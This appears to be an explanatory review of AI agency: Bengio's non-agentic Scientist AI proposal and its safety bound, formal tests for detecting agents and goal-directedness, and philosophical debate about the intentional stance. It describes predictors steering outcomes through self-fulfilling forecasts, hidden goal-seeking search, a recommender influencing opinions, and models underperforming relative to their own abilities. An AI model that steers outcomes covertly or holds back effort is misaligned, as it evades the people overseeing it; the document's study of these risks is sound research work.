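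Earlier work on oracles, AI systems that only answer questions, concentrated on containing a system that might already have goals. One idea from that work was to cut the connection between an answer and its effects by asking a counterfactual question, such as how likely a run would be if nobody saw the forecast. This question has one correct answer, and the system can't make its forecast more accurate by causing a panic. But the answer may be wrong about the actual world, where people do see the forecast. If the chance of a run would be 0.6 with no forecast, publishing 0.6 raises it to 0.99.

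### The Scientist AI proposal

In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) propose building advanced AI as a pure predictor. They argue that agents with superhuman abilities could escape human control, and that science doesn't need such agents because a system can explain the world, and even predict how agents will behave, without being one. Their *Scientist AI* would have a world model that generates theories to explain data and an inference machine that uses those theories to answer questions. They want to use it to do research, to build later AI systems more safely, and to block dangerous actions by other AI systems.

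*The Scientist AI* (Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) bases the design on a definition of agency with three components: affordances (the actions available to a system), goal-directedness and intelligence. Each is a matter of degree. The plan is to limit affordances and goal-directedness while increasing intelligence.

The 2026 safety paper contrasts the predictor with a base model, which can learn to continue a flat-earth web page in the voice of its author. The Scientist AI's training data would instead record that the claim appeared on a certain website in a certain year, and treat the truth of the claim as a hidden variable. The predictor would then have to explain why someone wrote the page, and could give the claim itself a very low probability. The predictor's target is the exact Bayesian answer, given the data and a prior.

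The central requirement is that training be *consequence-invariant*, so that it never favours a predictor because of what its answers bring about. Bengio and colleagues illustrate this with a number that goes up or down by one at each step. If the predictor publishes a probability of a rise between ¼ and ¾, that becomes the true probability. The predictor could push the number towards 10 by publishing ¾ whenever the number is below 10 and ¼ whenever it is above, and every forecast would be correct. Accuracy alone therefore can't rule out steering. Consequence invariance rules it out here because it requires the predictor to treat mirror-image futures alike, and steering towards 10 favours futures near 10 over their mirror images near −10.

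But as Bengio and colleagues acknowledge, the requirement allows a pull towards 0, because such a pull is its own mirror image. A predictor that published ¾ below 0 and ¼ above 0 would behave like a thermostat with a setpoint of 0. The definition therefore rules out many kinds of steering by a predictor, but not all.

### How strong the safety argument is

The main theorem in the 2026 paper limits the probability that training produces a dangerous predictor:

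P(dangerous) ≤ C × R

If randomly initialised predictors are sorted into groups with similar training losses, R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group. C is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. Bengio and colleagues expect R to be tiny because serious harm would require many coordinated mistakes. In their example, a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot would have to misjudge 100 dangerous messages to each of 100 users. If 1% of predictors made any given mistake and the mistakes were independent, the share that made all 10,000 would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰.

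The result depends mostly on the assumptions about C and R, which nobody can yet calculate. The theorem does not require the mistakes to be independent, but the figure of 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰ does, and real mistakes often have a common cause. If a single misunderstanding about one style of manipulation caused all 10,000 mistakes, the share could be as high as 1%. Bengio and colleagues call the number illustrative and suggest that researchers search for dangerous predictors among those with similar losses. Such a search could refute the claim that R is small by finding many of them, but it could not prove the claim.

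The forum post *Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI* calls the plan unworkable and objects that enough intelligence can trivially lead to affordances and goal-directedness. If this means that any sufficiently good model must have goals, it seems wrong. A more accurate equation for the toy room still wouldn't prefer one temperature to another. The worry is more serious for a trained network, which might develop an internal search for ways to reach a goal because the search helps it predict. Bengio and colleagues reply that such a hidden search would be dangerous only if it also produced many coordinated errors, so their answer again depends on R.

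Another participant in the forum discussion suggests that agency helps a system become capable, so a predictor might need more computing power to reach the same ability. The extra training could then bring back some of the agency that the design was meant to avoid, though nobody has measured the net effect.

### Where the project stands

Bengio founded LawZero in Montreal in June 2025, with $40 million from philanthropic donors. In September 2026, LawZero (2026) announced up to 300 million Canadian dollars from Canada and Germany. The money will pay for a Berlin office and a partnership to provide computing power in Canada, according to *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany* (Soltys, 2026).

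The system is less developed than its funding might suggest. The safety paper sets requirements for converting ordinary text into records of who claimed what, but gives no algorithm for this. It also says the predictor should not start from an existing language model, so developers would have to train it from scratch. Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, a favourable article from November 2026, reports that LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027, starting with the guardrail.

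LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) notes that the safety argument doesn't cover deliberate misuse, isolated honest mistakes or larger agentic systems built on the predictor. LawZero is already researching such systems.

### From a forecast to a choice

The toy room's predictive controller is an agent made by adding one rule to a predictor. The room's equation only predicts the temperature each heater setting would produce, and the added rule is to use the setting whose predicted temperature is closest to 20°. The same equation would also work with a rule to use the setting whose predicted temperature is furthest from 20°.

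A world model on its own doesn't rank outcomes or turn a ranking into an action. The theorems about capable agents don't show otherwise, because they show only that an agent that succeeds at many goals has a world model.

Raymond D, a commenter on the 2025 proposal, makes a similar point about chess. A system trained only to classify moves by quality would become a chess player as soon as people started playing its top-rated moves. Raymond D concludes that the proposal draws too sharp a line between agents and other systems. The example shows that the line can be easy to cross, but the classifier is already closer to it than the room's equation is. A move's quality depends on how much it helps a player win, so the classifier has learned a ranking and lacks only the step of choosing the top-ranked move.

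Others in the discussion asked whether a model and the way people use it might together be an agent, even if neither is one alone. Bengio and colleagues accept this possibility in the 2026 paper, writing that a system can be agentic even if its predictor is not. Their guardrail, a simple case, compares the odds of harm if the system releases an answer with the odds if it withholds the answer, and blocks the release if the log-odds would rise too much. If withholding the forecast left the chance of a bank run at 0.05, releasing a forecast of 0.99 would raise the log-odds by about 7.5, so the guardrail would probably block it. The guardrail selects actions by their predicted effects, but people can check its criterion because it is written down.

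A reply in the forum discussion explains why the predictor may still be safer than an agent. An agent's outputs depend on how people will respond to them. If an agent wants a warm room and learns that its owner always does the opposite of what it recommends, it will recommend turning the heater off. An oracle that reports what each setting would do gives the same answer whatever the owner plans to do with it. (The reply sets aside self-fulfilling forecasts.)

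This protection weakens when people ask for plans instead of forecasts. A participant in the discussion gives the example of someone who asks an oracle what code to put into a robot and then installs the answer. If the person asks what a particular program would make the robot do, the oracle only has to predict, but if they ask which program would make the robot most successful, it has to compare programs by their effects and pick one. A person who installs that program without checking it has left the whole choice to the oracle.

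## Tests that separate agents from other systems

If someone installs a program that an oracle picked, we can't tell by intuition whether the agent is the person, the oracle or the two together. Researchers have proposed formal tests for such questions, and four are exact enough to apply to a doorstop or a thermostat. These four use different kinds of evidence and often give different results.

### Changing what actions do

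In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton and colleagues propose that a system is an agent if it would change its policy if its actions had different effects. Their main example is a mouse that starts on the middle of three squares. It chooses to go left or right, but the floor is icy, so it reaches the side it chose with probability 0.75 and the opposite side otherwise. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and on the left with probability 0.1.

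If the mouse chooses right, it gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70. If it chooses left, the probability is 0.30. An experimenter can change either figure:

| | Chance of cheese if it chooses right | Chance of cheese if it chooses left |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original set-up | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| Cheese on the right with probability 0.1 | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| Mouse goes where it meant to with probability 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.70 |
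| Both changes | 0.70 | 0.30 |

A mouse that wants cheese, and has had enough trials to notice the change, chooses left in the second and third rows. A clockwork mouse that always goes right does just as well in the first row, so an observer needs the other rows to tell the two apart.

Kenton and colleagues give each ordinary variable (the mouse's choice, its position, whether it gets the cheese) a *mechanism variable*, which fixes how the ordinary variable depends on the others. The mechanism is 0.75 for the position, 0.9 for getting the cheese, and the mouse's policy for the choice. Moving the cheese in a single trial leaves the mechanisms unchanged, and the mouse can't prepare for it, but moving it in every trial changes a mechanism and gives the mouse time to learn.

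The procedure for finding agents holds everything fixed except two variables, changes one of them and checks whether the other responds. Here the mouse's policy responds to both the ice and the cheese. Two more experiments show what the mouse is after:

- Feed the mouse equally often wherever it ends up. Its policy no longer responds to the ice, so its position mattered only as a means to the cheese.
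- Carry the mouse to a random square whatever it chooses. Its policy no longer responds to the location of the cheese, so it had been responding because its choice made a difference.

The procedure therefore labels the mouse's choice as a decision and getting the cheese as its goal. Kenton and colleagues prove that these labels are correct under strong assumptions, including that agents choose optimally after every intervention and that the experimenter can set every mechanism freely. The procedure can fail when agents interact. It treats a person and a robot assistant with the same goal as one agent, and it misses an agent that can affect its own payoff only through another agent's response.

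The test can also detect influence that a designer meant to rule out. Some researchers had proposed that a content recommender should maximise the clicks predicted by a model of the user, instead of actual clicks, so that it would have no incentive to change the user's opinions. Kenton and colleagues point out that such a model would usually be built from past clicks. If people began to react differently to recommendations, the model would change, and so would the recommender's policy. By their test, the recommender's influence on opinions would therefore be goal-directed.

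### Thermostats, designers and frozen policies

The rock in the pipe fails this test. A thermostat fails too, because if someone replaces the heater with a cooler, it still switches the device on when the room is cold.

But the thermostat's designers would have built it differently if they had known about the cooler. Kenton and colleagues therefore count the thermostat and the process that created it, taken together, as an agent. They likewise count the training process in reinforcement learning as an agent, because it would produce a different policy in a different environment, but the trained policy generally isn't one once it stops learning.

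They consider this an important insight, because simple agents get much of their goal-directedness from whatever made them. Awkwardly, it also means that a mason who cuts a stone to fit a pipe forms an agent with the stone, which goes on blocking the pipe long after the mason has left. Similarly, someone worried about what a trained policy will do next has to deal with the policy, even if the agent was the training process.

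A language model's weights are usually frozen too, but it can respond to new information in its prompt. Kenton and colleagues count people as agents partly because it is easy to tell a person that an action now has a different effect. In a forum post, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues use Dennett's scale, which ranks agents by whether they adapt through evolution, experience, planning or learning from others. They put language models at the top because a model can learn some things from its prompt and has learned many more from people's writing.

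Suppose a language model controls the toy room and reads that the heater now cools. If it stops switching the device on in cold weather, it has adapted to that change. To test for this, it seems better to compare what the model does with and without the message than to check whether its policy changed. A policy maps the whole history to an action, and the message is part of the history, so the model can adapt while its policy stays the same. This is also true of a person who hears the news, so requiring a changed policy would exclude people too.

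A thermostat with a lever for "heating" and "cooling" also passes the test for this one change, if someone moves the lever. The language model can cope with more changes than the thermostat can. It would be stronger evidence of agency if the model worked out from the falling temperature, without being told, that the heater had become a cooler.

### Comparing a goal with a rule

The test in *Agents and Devices* needs only a record of behaviour. Orseau and colleagues compare two explanations of the record. A *device* follows a rule that turns its inputs directly into actions, while an *agent* chooses the best action for some goal, apart from occasional mistakes. The observer averages over many possible rules to get D, the probability that the device explanation gave to the observed actions, and over many possible goals to get A, the same figure for the agent explanation. If the two explanations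 start out equally likely, Bayes's rule gives

P(agent | behaviour) = A / (A + D)

One test compares two explanations for how a triangle moves around a grid containing walls and four coloured balloons. The triangle could be a device that chooses each move based on the kind of square ahead and its previous move, which allows more than 10¹⁴ different rules. Or it could be an agent whose goal is to reach one of the balloons. The table gives the surprise of each record of moves under both explanations, and the odds that follow from the difference.

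| What the triangle did | Surprise if a device | Surprise if an agent | Odds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ran in circles for 25 steps | 18.01 | 37.48 | Device, about 290 million to 1 |
| Turned whenever it met a wall | 20.09 | 45.55 | Device, about 110 billion to 1 |
| Went straight to a balloon | 18.16 | 11.31 | Agent, about 940 to 1 |
| Took 66 steps to a balloon 36 steps away | 83.53 | 72.04 | Agent, about 98,000 to 1 |
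| Made 100 random moves | 141.64 | 144.11 | Device, about 12 to 1 |

An agent can therefore be inefficient. The balloon in the fourth row was hard to reach, so a system without a goal would have been unlikely to get there even by a clumsy route.

The result depends on which goals the observer considers. In another record, the triangle headed for one balloon and then turned toward a different one. The surprise was 64.49 if the triangle was a device and 92.14 if it was an agent with a single goal, so the record favoured the device. When Orseau and colleagues allowed agents to change goals occasionally, the surprise under the agent hypothesis fell to 30.30, and the same record became overwhelming evidence of an agent.

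The result also depends on which rules count as possible devices. If they include every computer program, some "devices" are programs that plan toward a goal, so the odds can never favor the agent explanation by more than a fixed amount. Orseau and colleagues suggest giving slow programs less weight. Nearly everything may then look like an agent, because the agent explanation isn't penalized for the time its planning takes, so they suggest a further penalty for goals. The odds then depend partly on how large the observer makes each penalty.

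Kenton and colleagues object that the test uses only what a system does, so it may classify something as an agent because its behaviour happens to be optimal, like the rock in the pipe. But the formula gives the rock even odds of being an agent or a device, because something with only one possible action is certain to take it under either explanation. A better example for the objection is a wind-up toy that happens to roll along the shortest path to a balloon. If someone moved the balloon and added the toy's next run to the record, the odds would shift toward a device. The formula can therefore use experimental results, but it doesn't require them.

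Their other objection is that the test is of little use for very simple choices. A mouse that goes right once is as easy to explain by "go right" as by "get the cheese".

For complex systems, the two tests can give opposite answers. Orseau and colleagues discuss the policy network of AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program. The network plays well by reacting to the current position, even without searching ahead. A mechanical description of it is mostly a huge list of numbers, whereas the description "it wants to win at Go" is short and predicts good moves. The network therefore looks like an agent in this comparison, although it no longer learns.

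### Finding beliefs in internal states

*Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs* (Biehl and Virgo, 2022) looks inside the system instead. A POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, is the kind of problem the corridor robot had, with a reward for each action in each state. The system is a machine whose internal state determines its output.

The machine solves the problem if an observer can assign a belief about the hidden state to each internal state m, in such a way that two conditions hold. After every input, the machine must move to an internal state whose belief is the exact answer from Bayes's rule. Its output must also be the best action given its belief:

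ω(m) = π*(ψ(m))

Here ψ(m) is the belief assigned to m, π* is the optimal policy and ω(m) is the machine's output. Biehl and Virgo call the machine and the problem, taken together, an agent.

One example is a machine based on a problem with two hidden states that Edward Sondik published in 1978. The machine stores a number between 0 and 1, which the observer treats as the probability of the first hidden state. When the number is 0.5, the machine takes the second action. If it then receives the first of its two inputs, the number changes to 0.648. Under the problem's probabilities, the second action leads to the first hidden state with probability 0.45, and that input has probability 0.9 in the first state and 0.4 in the second. Bayes's rule gives (0.45 × 0.9)/(0.45 × 0.9 + 0.55 × 0.4) = 0.648, which matches the machine's new number.

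As in the theorem of Virgo and colleagues, the beliefs must be consistent but need not be true. The interpretation depends only on the machine, so a thermostat keeps the same interpretation when someone swaps the heater for a cooler. It then counts as an agent with a mistaken belief about its heater, whereas Kenton and colleagues take its failure to adapt to the swap as evidence that it isn't an agent.

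The definition is very permissive. For any deterministic machine, an observer can invent a problem whose hidden state is a copy of the machine's own internal state and whose reward is 1 for whatever the machine does next. The machine then has perfect beliefs and always acts optimally, so even a clock or a doorstop meets the definition. A utility function that rewards a system for following its own policy makes any system optimal in the same way. To exclude such cases, the definition would need to limit which problems count.

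The definition is very strict when applied to a problem that someone cares about. It excludes a chess engine that sometimes makes a second-best move and a robot that rounds its probabilities. Biehl and Virgo acknowledge that they require exact Bayesian updating to keep the definition precise, not because they consider it realistic. They also acknowledge that other notions of agent are possible.

### Measuring how well a goal predicts behaviour

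*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) scores how goal-directed a system is rather than giving a yes-or-no answer. The more a goal helps an observer predict the system's choices, the higher the system scores for that goal.

To make predictions, the observer needs a model of an agent that has the goal but may pursue it badly. For each level of success, MacDermott and colleagues take the most random policy that achieves it, because that policy assumes nothing about the agent beyond the goal and its level of success. For a single choice, such a policy takes action a with probability

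p(a) ∝ exp(β × expected utility of a)

The number β measures how strongly the goal affects the choice. At β = 0 all actions are equally likely, and as β grows the best action becomes almost certain. The score, called *maximum entropy goal-directedness* or MEG, uses the β that predicts the system best:

MEG = max over β of E[ln p(a) − ln(1/n)]

where n is the number of options and the average E is over the system's actual choices. Subtracting ln(1/n) compares the prediction with a blind guess. For a series of choices, the observer adds up the terms.

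Suppose a mouse can see where the cheese is and goes toward it 80% of the time. The best prediction gives that direction a probability of 0.8, so the average logarithm of the predicted probability is 0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2 = −0.50. A blind guess gets ln 0.5 = −0.69, and the mouse's score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two options. A doorstop scores zero because it has only one option.

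The score is also zero for any goal that the system can't affect. Doubling every utility doesn't change the score, because halving β then gives the same predictions. But a mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69, since a negative β predicts its behavior perfectly. MacDermott and colleagues note that one could give such a mouse a negative score instead.

If the observer doesn't know the goal, a computer can search for the utility function that gives the highest score. Both versions of the test, with the goal known and unknown, were tried in a small grid with a cliff along the top row and wind that sometimes blows the agent toward it. As the share of random moves rose from 10% to 90%, the score for the intended goal fell from 2.4 to 0.008, and the score for the best-fitting goal fell from 26.1 to 0.09.

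A second experiment made the goal easier by enlarging it from one square to four, and used an optimal policy for each size. The score for the intended goal fell from 37.8 to 18.9, because more policies reach the larger goal and success is therefore weaker evidence of trying. The score for the best-fitting goal hardly changed (34.3 and 35.4). With the larger goal, the agent always headed for the nearest goal squares, so a utility function that rewarded only those squares predicted its moves better than one that rewarded all four.

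This measure doesn't need mechanism variables. MacDermott and colleagues consider the reliance on them a weakness of *Discovering Agents*. That paper doesn't define what makes a variable a mechanism. Its procedure finds an agent in a diagram of the mouse that includes mechanism variables, but not in one that represents the same facts without them.

But the new measure also has the problem of accidental success. Suppose an observer treats the size of the rock in the pipe as a choice among ten sizes, only one of which stops the water completely. The rock then gets the maximum score of ln 10, or 2.30, for stopping the water.

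The score also depends on which outcomes the observer includes. A deterministic policy gets the highest possible score for the goal of taking exactly the actions it takes. MacDermott and colleagues conclude that measuring a language model's goal-directedness toward its own text would reveal little. They treat a low score as a lack of evidence of goal-directedness, since the system may have a goal that nobody thought to test.

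*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025) raises three further difficulties. If the maze contains no cheese, a mouse searching for some scores the same as one wandering. The score doesn't reveal whether a mouse wants this piece of cheese, any cheese or an end to its hunger. And if two mice compete for the cheese, each one's best move depends on what the other will do, and the calculation grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions. Experiments could partly resolve the second difficulty. For example, someone could swap the cheese for another food and see whether the mouse still comes. But there are always finer distinctions that nobody has tested, and Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that no objective measure is possible.

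### Language models in small worlds

A system may fail at a task because it isn't trying or because it isn't able. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, separate the two by comparing a model's result with what its own abilities would allow:

goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) / (result with full use of its abilities − random result)

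Suppose a model has to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. Random choices would give 15 cm on average, full use of the model's abilities would give 18 cm, and the model actually gets 17 cm. Its score is then (17 − 15)/(18 − 15), or 2/3. A model with poor abilities can still score 1 by making full use of them.

Everitt and colleagues estimated models' abilities from smaller tasks. In one experiment, models had to build a tower from the tallest blocks, measuring the blocks with an unreliable ruler as many times as they liked. The researchers first asked eight models only to estimate the height of a block, and then gave them the whole task. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was just the first step, and most built worse towers than their estimated abilities allowed. Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote that it should probably measure each block several times, but then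 measured each one only once.

Telling a model to "really go for it" helped somewhat, and telling it that its answer didn't matter made it do worse. The models date from spring 2025 or earlier, so their scores don't describe current systems. The method also assumes that models try at least as hard on the small tasks as on the large one. It measures effort only toward the goal in the prompt, so a model that stopped early because its developers trained it to be brief would score low even though it was pursuing another goal.

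In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested a model's behaviour and examined the network's internals. They asked GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, to navigate fully visible grids to a goal square. The share of optimal moves fell from 97.3% on the smallest grids to 78.7% on the largest.

They then reflected or rotated the grids, or swapped the starting point with the goal. None of these changes significantly affected performance, so the model was using the layout rather than a fixed habit such as drifting to the right. This is some evidence of the adaptation that Kenton and colleagues look for, but it is incomplete because each move still had its usual effect. A closer test would change those effects, for example by making "left" move the model to the right.

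The model also did things that the stated goal doesn't explain. In a maze with a key but no door, it picked up the useless key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wrong moves were toward the key. Arghal and colleagues suggest the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games.

To find out how the model represented the grid, the researchers trained a second, small network to reconstruct the map from the model's internal activity. The reconstructed maps were blurry but usually placed the model and the goal near their true positions. On average, 57.9% of the model's wrong moves would have been correct if its reconstructed map had been accurate. Many of its mistakes may therefore come from a poor map rather than a weak goal, which behaviour alone couldn't have shown. But altering the activity used to reconstruct the maps didn't reliably change the model's moves, so the researchers haven't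 shown that the model uses this map to choose its moves.

### Where the tests disagree

In the first column of the table, the verdicts on the thermostat and the trained policy come from Kenton and colleagues. Orseau and colleagues describe the thermostat as a borderline case. Most of the other entries come from applying the definitions to cases their authors didn't work through.

| | Kenton and colleagues | Orseau and colleagues | Biehl and Virgo | MacDermott and colleagues |
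| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Doorstop, or rock in a pipe | Not an agent | Even odds | Agent, for a trivial problem | Zero, if it has only one option |
| Thermostat | Agent only together with its designers | Roughly even odds | Agent, for a problem made to fit it | High for keeping the room near 20° |
| Thermostat wired to a cooler | Not an agent | Device, if 20° is the only goal considered | Same as before the rewiring | High for keeping the room away from 20° |
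| Chess engine | Agent if it adapts to new rules it is given | Agent | Not for winning at chess, unless it plays perfectly | High for winning |
| Trained policy that no longer learns | Usually not an agent | Agent, if a simple goal predicts it best | Only if it is exactly optimal | High, if it succeeds at something difficult |
| Language model with a task | Agent for changes that it learns about and adapts to | Agent, if the task predicts its actions best | Not for most real tasks | Depends on the outcome measured |

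The tests can disagree about the trained policy without contradicting each other, because a goal can be the best way to predict what the policy does in familiar conditions even if the policy fails to adapt when its actions have new effects. For example, an opponent playing Go against AlphaGo's network under the usual rules should predict its moves by considering what wins, but if the rules change and the network isn't retrained, the opponent should expect it to keep playing by the old ones.

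Biehl and Virgo's test gives different results from the others because it requires a system to solve a problem perfectly but lets the observer choose any problem. A doorstop can pass because it perfectly solves the problem of staying where it is, while a chess engine fails when the chosen problem is chess, because no engine plays perfectly.

MacDermott and colleagues suggest that their measure might distinguish true goals from accidental ones if researchers applied it to a system's behaviour under interventions. For example, suppose the thermostat's room is always cold, and in half of the trials, chosen at random, someone has replaced the heater with a cooler. The thermostat switches the device on every time, which is right in only half the trials, so the goal of warming the room predicts its choices no better than a blind guess, and the thermostat scores zero. A person who knows which device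 is connected and always chooses correctly scores 0.69. A language model that reads which device is connected and chooses correctly 90% of the time scores 0.37.

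## Whether agency lies in the system or in its description

Each of the four tests leaves some choices to the observer, and whether the same thermostat counts as an agent or a device can depend on those choices. Dennett rejects the conclusion that agency is therefore only a way of describing things, although his account of the chess computer is the usual starting point for that view.

### Three stances

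Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, describes three ways to predict what something will do. From the *physical stance*, we use its physical make-up and the laws of physics. A cook does this when predicting what will happen to a pot left on the burner. From the *design stance*, we assume that it will work as designed. Almost anyone can tell when an alarm clock will ring by looking at its settings, without knowing whether it runs on a spring or a battery. If someone fills the clock with liquid helium, this method fails and we have to use the physical stance again. From the *intentional stance*, we treat the thing as a rational agent. We work out what it ought to believe, given its situation, and what it ought to want, given its purpose, and predict that it will act on those beliefs to get what it wants.

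Dennett holds that any system really has beliefs and desires if this third method yields many reliable predictions of its behaviour, because there is nothing more to having them. A lectern seems to qualify, since we could correctly predict that it will stay put by supposing that it believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants to stay there. Dennett answers that we already knew the lectern would stay put and chose its beliefs and desires to fit, so the intentional stance gave us no new predictions. The same answer applies to the doorstop.

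But whether a prediction is new seems to depend on the observer. An engineer who understands a thermostat doesn't need to attribute beliefs to it, and the philosopher Robert Nozick suggested that Martians with perfect physics might not need to attribute beliefs to us. Dennett replies that these Martians could predict every movement of a stockbroker's fingers during an order for 500 shares of General Motors and still miss a real pattern, namely that countless other movements, or another broker's, would have had the same effect on the market. Observers can choose whether to adopt the intentional stance, but how well it works is a matter of fact.

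When someone seems to hold contradictory beliefs, two interpretations may predict the person's behaviour about equally well. Dennett accepts that neither interpretation is the correct one in such cases.

*Can AI systems have free will?* claims more cautiously that the usefulness of treating a system as an agent is at least good evidence that it is one. The evidence is better if the resulting predictions hold in new conditions. The forum post *grokking the intentional stance* points out that we could require this, which would exclude the rock that happens to fit a pipe.

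*Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* proposes the further condition that describing a system as wanting something must unite facts that a mechanical description leaves separate. Saying that an animal wants food does this, because the animal seeks food in many ways and in response to many different sensations, and no single chemical mechanism is likely to cover exactly those behaviours. A simple thermostat fails the condition, since one mechanism explains every occasion on which it "wants" heat.

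People also adopt the intentional stance when it doesn't help. According to *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), people may attribute intentions to a computer because of their own habits of interpretation rather than anything the computer can do. Dennett's criterion partly guards against this, because it depends on how good the predictions are, not on how natural the description feels.

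### Four conditions and the choices behind them

Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde (2009), in *Defining Agency*, try to define agents without relying on an observer. They require an agent to be an individual distinct from its environment, to be an active source of its interactions with that environment, and to regulate those interactions by a norm of its own. A norm makes failure possible. A planet can't fail to follow the laws of nature, but an animal can fail to find food. Only the last of these five cases meets all three conditions:

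| | Individual | Active source | Own norm |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gas in a container | No | No | No |
| Cell that takes in water by passive osmosis | Yes | No | Yes, if this benefits the cell |
| Person with a Parkinson's tremor | Yes | Yes | No |
| Kitten whose mother warms it | Yes | No | Yes |
| Bacterium that swims towards food | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Abel and colleagues split the last condition in two, which gives four: having a boundary, being the source of one's actions, having a goal or norm, and adapting one's behaviour to pursue it. They argue that to apply any of the four, an observer must make a choice that the system doesn't determine. They call a set of such choices a *reference frame*.

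To illustrate the choice of boundary, Abel and colleagues use the physicist Niels Bohr's example of a person with a stick. The stick can count as part of the person or part of the surroundings, depending on what the person is doing. The boundary of a learning program can likewise include its random-number generator and whole neural network, or only the network's last few layers, and the program's optimal policy can depend on which we choose. This kind of relativity is fairly harmless, because different boundaries pick out different systems. It is unsurprising, for example, that a person with a stick can reach things that the person alone can't. Abel and colleagues anticipate this reply and do not rely on boundaries alone.

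Being the source of an action is harder to define. When a wrecking ball knocks down a wall, we could call the fall the wall's action, but the energy came from the ball and its operator. A bird that flaps its wings seems to be the source of its own movement. Abel and colleagues point out that a formal test of whether a system is the source of its actions depends on which variables the observer puts in the causal model. Kenton and colleagues acknowledged this about their own test.

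Energy doesn't settle whether a system is acting, either. Barandiaran and colleagues note that a gliding bird steers with tiny wing movements while the wind carries it, and that someone who dives off a cliff falls much like someone who slips. They therefore look for moments when the system changes the terms of its interaction with the environment, as the diver does by jumping. They admit that the modeller often decides what counts as changing the terms and what is just more interaction.

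Abel and colleagues discuss goals using the example of a broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20°. Every behaviour fits some reward, so an observer needs a further principle, such as simplicity or usefulness for prediction, to separate meaningful goals from meaningless ones.

Their example for adaptation is a fixed policy, which always responds to the same input with the same action. If any change in output counts as adaptation, the policy adapts whenever its input changes, but if only a change in the policy itself counts, it never adapts.

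Abel and colleagues conclude, on philosophical grounds, that any measurement of agency is relative to a frame. They leave a formal proof and a mathematical definition of a frame to later work.

### Does needing a frame make agency relative?

Velocity also depends on a frame of reference. If a passenger walks forward at 1 metre per second in a train moving at 30, the passenger's speed is 1 metre per second relative to the train and 31 relative to the track. Both figures are correct and anyone can measure them. It would be wrong to say that the passenger is moving at 5 metres per second relative to the track.

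Once the observer has stated the frame, a claim about agency can be wrong in the same way. Suppose an observer draws the boundary around a thermostat's casing, takes the room's temperature and the switch as the variables, and proposes the goal of keeping the room at 20°. The observer counts a response as adaptation only if it still serves that goal when the switch's effect changes. In this frame the thermostat isn't an agent, whatever the observer expected, because it fails when someone swaps the heater for a cooler. If any response to temperature counted as adaptation, the thermostat would meet that condition. The two results don't conflict, because they concern different abilities of the same device.

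An experiment can also show that the broken thermostat doesn't have the goal of matching its dial. While the dial is at 20°, the thermostat behaves as if it had that goal, but if someone turns the dial to 23°, it still sets the room to 20°. This result is consistent with the goal "set the temperature to 20°", but only because the device has just one possible output. Like the lectern's desire to stay put, this goal adds nothing to what we already knew.

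A negative result may not mean that a system lacks agency, because something outside the system may be preventing it from acting. *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) points out that a brain doesn't lose its capacity for agency just because the body can't carry out the actions the brain intends.

Rajcic and Søgaard argue that measurements of goal-directedness reveal only a relation between a system and the framework used to observe it, not an objective property of the system. They are right about the relation, but a relation can be objective. Velocity, for example, is objective even though it is relative to a reference frame.

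The comparison with physics is limited because nobody has worked out rules for agency like those physicists have for motion. Physicists can convert a velocity from one frame to another, and in Newtonian physics all observers in steady motion agree about acceleration. Abel and colleagues also call the choice of frame arbitrary, which doesn't follow from its being a choice. They themselves suggest that predictive power might be a way to select frames, which would make some frames better than others.

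In *A minimalist account of agency in physics*, Barzegar, Margoni and Oriti accept more relativity than this. They define an agent as an information-processing system that models its environment for use in later interactions. Such a model needs parts to support it, so they hold that an atom is an agent if we regard it as a collection of particles but not if we regard it as a single unit. They also count both an ant and its anthill as agents, but this doesn't make agency depend on the description, because an ant and an anthill are different systems. The atom is a stranger case because the same object gets opposite verdicts. But it has parts whether or not a description mentions them, so the negative verdict seems to reflect what the description leaves out.

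### Goals that a system generates itself

Barandiaran and colleagues think that a real agent has to supply its own boundary and norms. If a system were an individual only because an observer drew a boundary around it, the observer would have to be an individual too. If the observer's individuality also depended on another observer, the explanation would never end.

A living cell makes its own boundary. It is a network of chemical processes, each of which depends on at least one other, helps to keep at least one other going, and would run down in isolation. The network produces the membrane that encloses it and holds it together. The cell's norms also come from this network, because some conditions keep it going and others destroy it. A bacterium swimming towards food pursues a goal that nobody assigned to it. *Emergence and Autonomous Agency* (Barandiaran, 2025) traces agency from self-maintaining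 protocells of this kind up to human autonomy.

On this view, a thermostat or a chess engine has at most a thin kind of agency. Barandiaran and colleagues would not use a system that optimises an externally fixed function as a model of agency. They don't require an agent to be alive, since they think other self-sustaining networks, such as patterns of brain activity or habits, could also qualify.

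A cleaning robot that returns to its charger is a hard case for the 2009 definition. The robot needs a charged battery to move, and it has to move to the charger to recharge the battery. Because each process depends on the other to continue, the robot arguably fits the wording of the definition, even though a factory built every part of it.

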